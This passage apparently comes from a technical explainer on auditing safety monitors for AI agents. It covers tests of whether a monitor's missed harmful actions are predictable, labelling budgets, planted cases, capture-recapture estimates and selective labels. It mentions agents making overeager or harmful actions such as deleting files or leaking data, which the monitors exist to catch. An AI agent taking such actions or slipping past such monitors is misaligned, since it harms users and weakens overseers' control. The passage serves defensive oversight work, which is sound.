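*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test of conditional independence can work in full generality when the variable being held fixed is continuous. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time when independence holds, however the data are distributed, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. This is no better than an auditor could do by ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in one audit out of 20.

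*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an example. In a version adapted to monitors, harm and the second monitor's verdict both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of the first monitor's score. Someone who knows the exact score and how to read it learns nothing more about harm from the verdict. But an auditor who compares cases with nearly equal scores will find that the verdict predicts harm. For every real dependence, there is a case of independence that looks the same in such a comparison, so a test that never mistakes independence for dependence can't detect real dependence.

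The theorem does not apply if the score takes only a few values, such as whole numbers from 0 to 100. The auditor can then shuffle verdicts among cases with exactly the same score. Rounding a finer score does not solve the problem, because the test then controls for the rounded score instead of the original, and a second monitor's verdicts may seem to predict harm only because they restore information that the rounding removed.

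With a continuous score, the pairing test has to assume that cases with similar scores are similar in other respects. Alur and colleagues assume that the expert's predictions change only gradually as the inputs change, and they assume nothing about how outcomes change. Chen and colleagues prove that it is enough for either the predictions or the outcomes to change slowly. For pairs, they show that the false alarm rate exceeds its nominal level by at most

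4 × Σ (difference in verdict probabilities) × (difference in harm probabilities)

where the sum covers all the pairs, and each difference is between the two scores in a pair. With 1,000 pairs, a difference of one percentage point in the chance of a flag and 0.1 points in the chance of harm, the excess is at most 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 4 points. A test designed for 5% false alarms would then have at most 9%. The earlier bound by Alur and colleagues uses only the difference in verdicts, and if the second monitor flags about half of all cases, it would allow false alarms nearly every time.

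Shah and Peters propose a different test, which replaces pairing with regression. The auditor estimates the harm rate h(S) and the second monitor's flag rate g(S) at each score. For each case, with V = 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, the auditor then calculates

(Y − h(S)) × (V − g(S))

If the verdict adds nothing to the score, the average should be close to zero, provided both rates are estimated well. Roughly, the product of their mean squared errors must be much smaller than one divided by the number of cases. The test can also miss a real pattern when the second monitor's flags mean more harm at some scores and less at others, because the products can cancel. A study by He and colleagues examined a more flexible family of tests that can detect such reversals, and found that errors in estimating these rates were the main cause of false alarms.

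### Training a model to find the pattern

An auditor without a second monitor can train one. The auditor splits the labelled passed cases in half, trains a model on one half to predict harm from the score and everything else on record, and tests it on the other half. If it predicts harm better than a model trained on the score alone, the misses are predictable. Alur and colleagues note that this approach does not usually produce a p-value as easy to interpret as theirs. The auditor can get such a p-value by using the trained model's verdicts in the pairing test, provided that the test cases were not used in training.

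If the model finds nothing that predicts the missed harm, a predictor may still exist, and a different model, other training cases or other features might reveal it. A random sample of 5,000 of monitor A's passed actions has a 77% chance of containing none of the 5 harmful ones. A model trained on a sample with no harmful actions cannot learn what a miss looks like, even though a one-line rule would identify the weak group. More data would not help if the records omit the relevant information, such as which files an agent had read an hour earlier.

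When a search finds no pattern, an auditor can test how sensitive it was by planting one in a copy of the data. For example, the auditor could pick a group of 500 passed actions, relabel 5% of them as harmful, and repeat the training. If the model doesn't find the planted group, its failure to find a pattern in the real data is no evidence against real groups of that size and harm rate.

### Five thousand labels, one harmful case

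All of these tests need examples of missed harm, which are rare by design. Monitor B passes 99,920 actions, of which 20 are harmful. If the developer labels a random sample of 5,000 passed actions, the expected number of harmful ones is 5,000 × 20/99,920, or about one, and the chance of finding none is 36%.

A developer cannot find a pattern from one harmful case. In the pairing test, the developer needs five informative pairs to get a p-value below 5%, even if the second monitor flags every miss. Collecting those pairs takes about 25,000 random labels on average, or about 50,000 if the second monitor flags only half of the misses.

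Labelling suspicious cases first is much more efficient. Suppose a second monitor flags 1,000 of the 99,920 passed actions, and the developer labels all of these plus 4,000 chosen at random from the rest.

| How the developer uses 5,000 labels | Harmful cases found if the flags include 10 of the 20 misses | Harmful cases found if the flags are unrelated to harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
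| All 1,000 flagged and 4,000 others | 10.4 | 1.0 |

Weighted sampling finds more harm only if the second monitor can predict the misses, so the search also tests the guarantee. If flagged and unflagged actions with the same score were equally dangerous, each harmful case found would have a one in five chance of having been flagged. The chance that ten out of ten would be flagged is about one in ten million.

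A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, but it still limits how strong a pattern could be. By the rule of three, if none of the 1,000 flagged actions is harmful, their harm rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That limit is 15 times the average rate for passed actions, so the developer has ruled out only patterns that raise the rate at least 15-fold. Ruling out a tenfold increase would take 1,500 flagged actions with no harm among them.

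For the comparison to be fair, the developer must choose unflagged actions with the same scores as the flagged ones. To estimate the total harm as well, the developer must give every action some chance of being selected and know what that chance is. Each harmful action found among the 4,000 unflagged ones would represent about 25 in the full set, so finding one would raise the estimate from 10 to 35.

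### Planted cases and late reports

A developer can also write harmful actions and mix them with real ones. This provides as many harmful cases as the developer can produce, but a test for patterns then relies on the planted actions resembling real misses with the same score. Anthropic's classifier, for example, missed real overeager actions about three times as often as it missed synthetic examples of data leaks.

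Planted cases can mislead in two ways. If their writers have a recognisable style, a second monitor may detect the style and seem to predict harm, much as the hand-written values in Xu's first benchmark gave away the leaks. If the writers don't think of the kind of action the first monitor really misses, the test won't contain it.

Some harm becomes known without labelling. A customer may report a leak, or an engineer may restore a deleted file from a backup. The hospital study partly used such outcomes, counting patients who returned within 30 days. The developer must wait long enough for harm to surface, but not so long that other events obscure its cause. Schechtman and colleagues found no significant link between advice in a student's first year and results after four years.

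Late reports are safe to use only if, among harmful actions with the same score, the chance that the harm is noticed doesn't depend on anything else the observer knows about the action. Suppose that 0.1% of the deletions and 0.1% of the data exports that the monitor passes are harmful. If people notice 80% of the harmful deletions but only 10% of the harmful exports, the reports will show harm rates of 0.08% and 0.01%. A developer who took the reports at face value would conclude that deletions are eight times as likely to be harmful as exports.

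### Estimating what two monitors both missed

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how inspectors use the same method, called capture-recapture, for defects. If one monitor catches n₁ harmful actions, another catches n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

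N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The method's main appeal is that the developer needs labels only for flagged actions. The formula assumes that the monitors catch harmful actions independently. If they do, the first monitor's catch rate equals the share of the second monitor's catches that the first also caught.

Suppose that monitor B catches 80 of 100 harmful actions and a second monitor catches 60.

| Second monitor's catches | Caught by both | Estimated total | True total |
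|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of B's catches and 12 of its misses | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| 52 of B's catches and 8 of its misses | 52 | 92 | 100 |
| 60 of B's catches and none of its misses | 60 | 80 | 100 |

In the first row, the monitors are independent and the estimate is correct. However, the second monitor catches 12 of B's 20 misses, so its verdict helps predict them and the uninformative-miss guarantee fails, unless the second monitor also flags most harmless actions. In the last row, the second monitor cannot predict any of B's misses, and the formula gives an estimate of zero misses for B. Capture-recapture is therefore least accurate when the guarantee holds. It can help estimate a miss rate, but a developer should not treat a large overlap as evidence of few misses.

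The middle row is close to what current language models might produce. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges, so the ten provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. If two monitors' misses had the same correlation, the developer would estimate that 4 harmful actions had escaped both, when the true number was 12.

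Choosing a different kind of monitor may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a separate class of judging model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared judges that read a model's internal activations with judges that answer in text, and found that the activation-reading judges' errors were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

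Errors can also push the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a citation count in which authors cited a result by either its label or its name, so the two lists seldom overlapped, which inflated the estimate. Two monitors that specialise in different kinds of harm would inflate the estimate in the same way.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on a related problem where the true answer was known. Two programs replayed AI agents' recorded actions while Theodoro shut down parts of the logging system, so that on average 6.8% of actions were in no log. A 95% interval based on both the activity logs and the final state of the files and records contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, not counting 23 others that Theodoro excluded for technical faults. An interval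 based only on the activity logs, which tended to fail together, contained the true number in only 10 runs.

In simulations, Theodoro then made the logs more likely to lose the actions that leave no trace in the final state. An increase of a fifth reduced the intervals' success rate from about 95% to 19%. The intervals barely widened, so a developer looking at them would have had no warning.

Theodoro also tried assuming a limit on the dependence instead of independence. The developer multiplies the estimated number of cases both monitors missed by a factor Γ and reports a range. With Γ = 1.5, the range contained the true number in 271 of the 277 runs, although Theodoro chose this value after seeing the results. For the two monitors in the middle row of the table, Γ would have to be about 2.8, and the developer could not learn this from the monitors' catches.

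### Harm labelled only when flagged

In many deployments, people review only what the monitor flags. The records then contain no confirmed misses, and a developer who treats unreviewed actions as harmless will calculate a miss rate of zero. The pairing test will also find nothing, because every passed action has the same label. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Alur and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because a hospital learns more about the patients it admits. They argue that their data largely solved it, because a specialist rather than the emergency physician usually decided on urgent procedures, and the hospitals could see whether discharged patients came back. The solution is incomplete because a discharged patient who needed a procedure but recovered without one would count as a good outcome.

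The corresponding remedy for a monitor is to review a random sample of the actions it passed, using reviewers who cannot see either monitor's verdict. Reviewers who know that the second monitor flagged an action may look harder for harm and find more of it, which would make the flags seem more informative than they are. Reviewing only the actions that users complain about is not a substitute, for the same reason that late reports can mislead.

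Blocked actions never got to cause harm, so reviewers have to judge what they would have done. The developer can leave these actions out of a test of misses, because the guarantee compares actions with the same score and blocked actions scored above the threshold.

### Repeating the audit

One audit covers the agent and the monitor as they were when the developer collected the cases. Repeating the audit raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Dividing the 5% by 12 keeps the yearly risk below 5%, but the pairing test then needs at least eight informative pairs instead of five. At one harmful case per 5,000 random labels, collecting eight pairs would take about 40,000 labels a month.

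Combining several months of data reduces the cost if the agent has not changed. If it has, the developer should pair only actions by the same version, because otherwise a difference between versions could look like a predictor of harm. Even then, the older cases may obscure a weakness that is new in the latest version. If the developer can afford 5,000 random labels a month and replaces the agent every two months, the labels will reveal about two missed harms per version, which is too few for any of these tests.

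Changing the monitor is easier to handle, because an action's harmfulness does not depend on which monitor scored it. The developer can run the new monitor on the old labelled cases and repeat the test, as long as the new monitor was not trained on them. The developer can also rerun the test with new observers, since a stronger model may find a pattern that last year's models could not.
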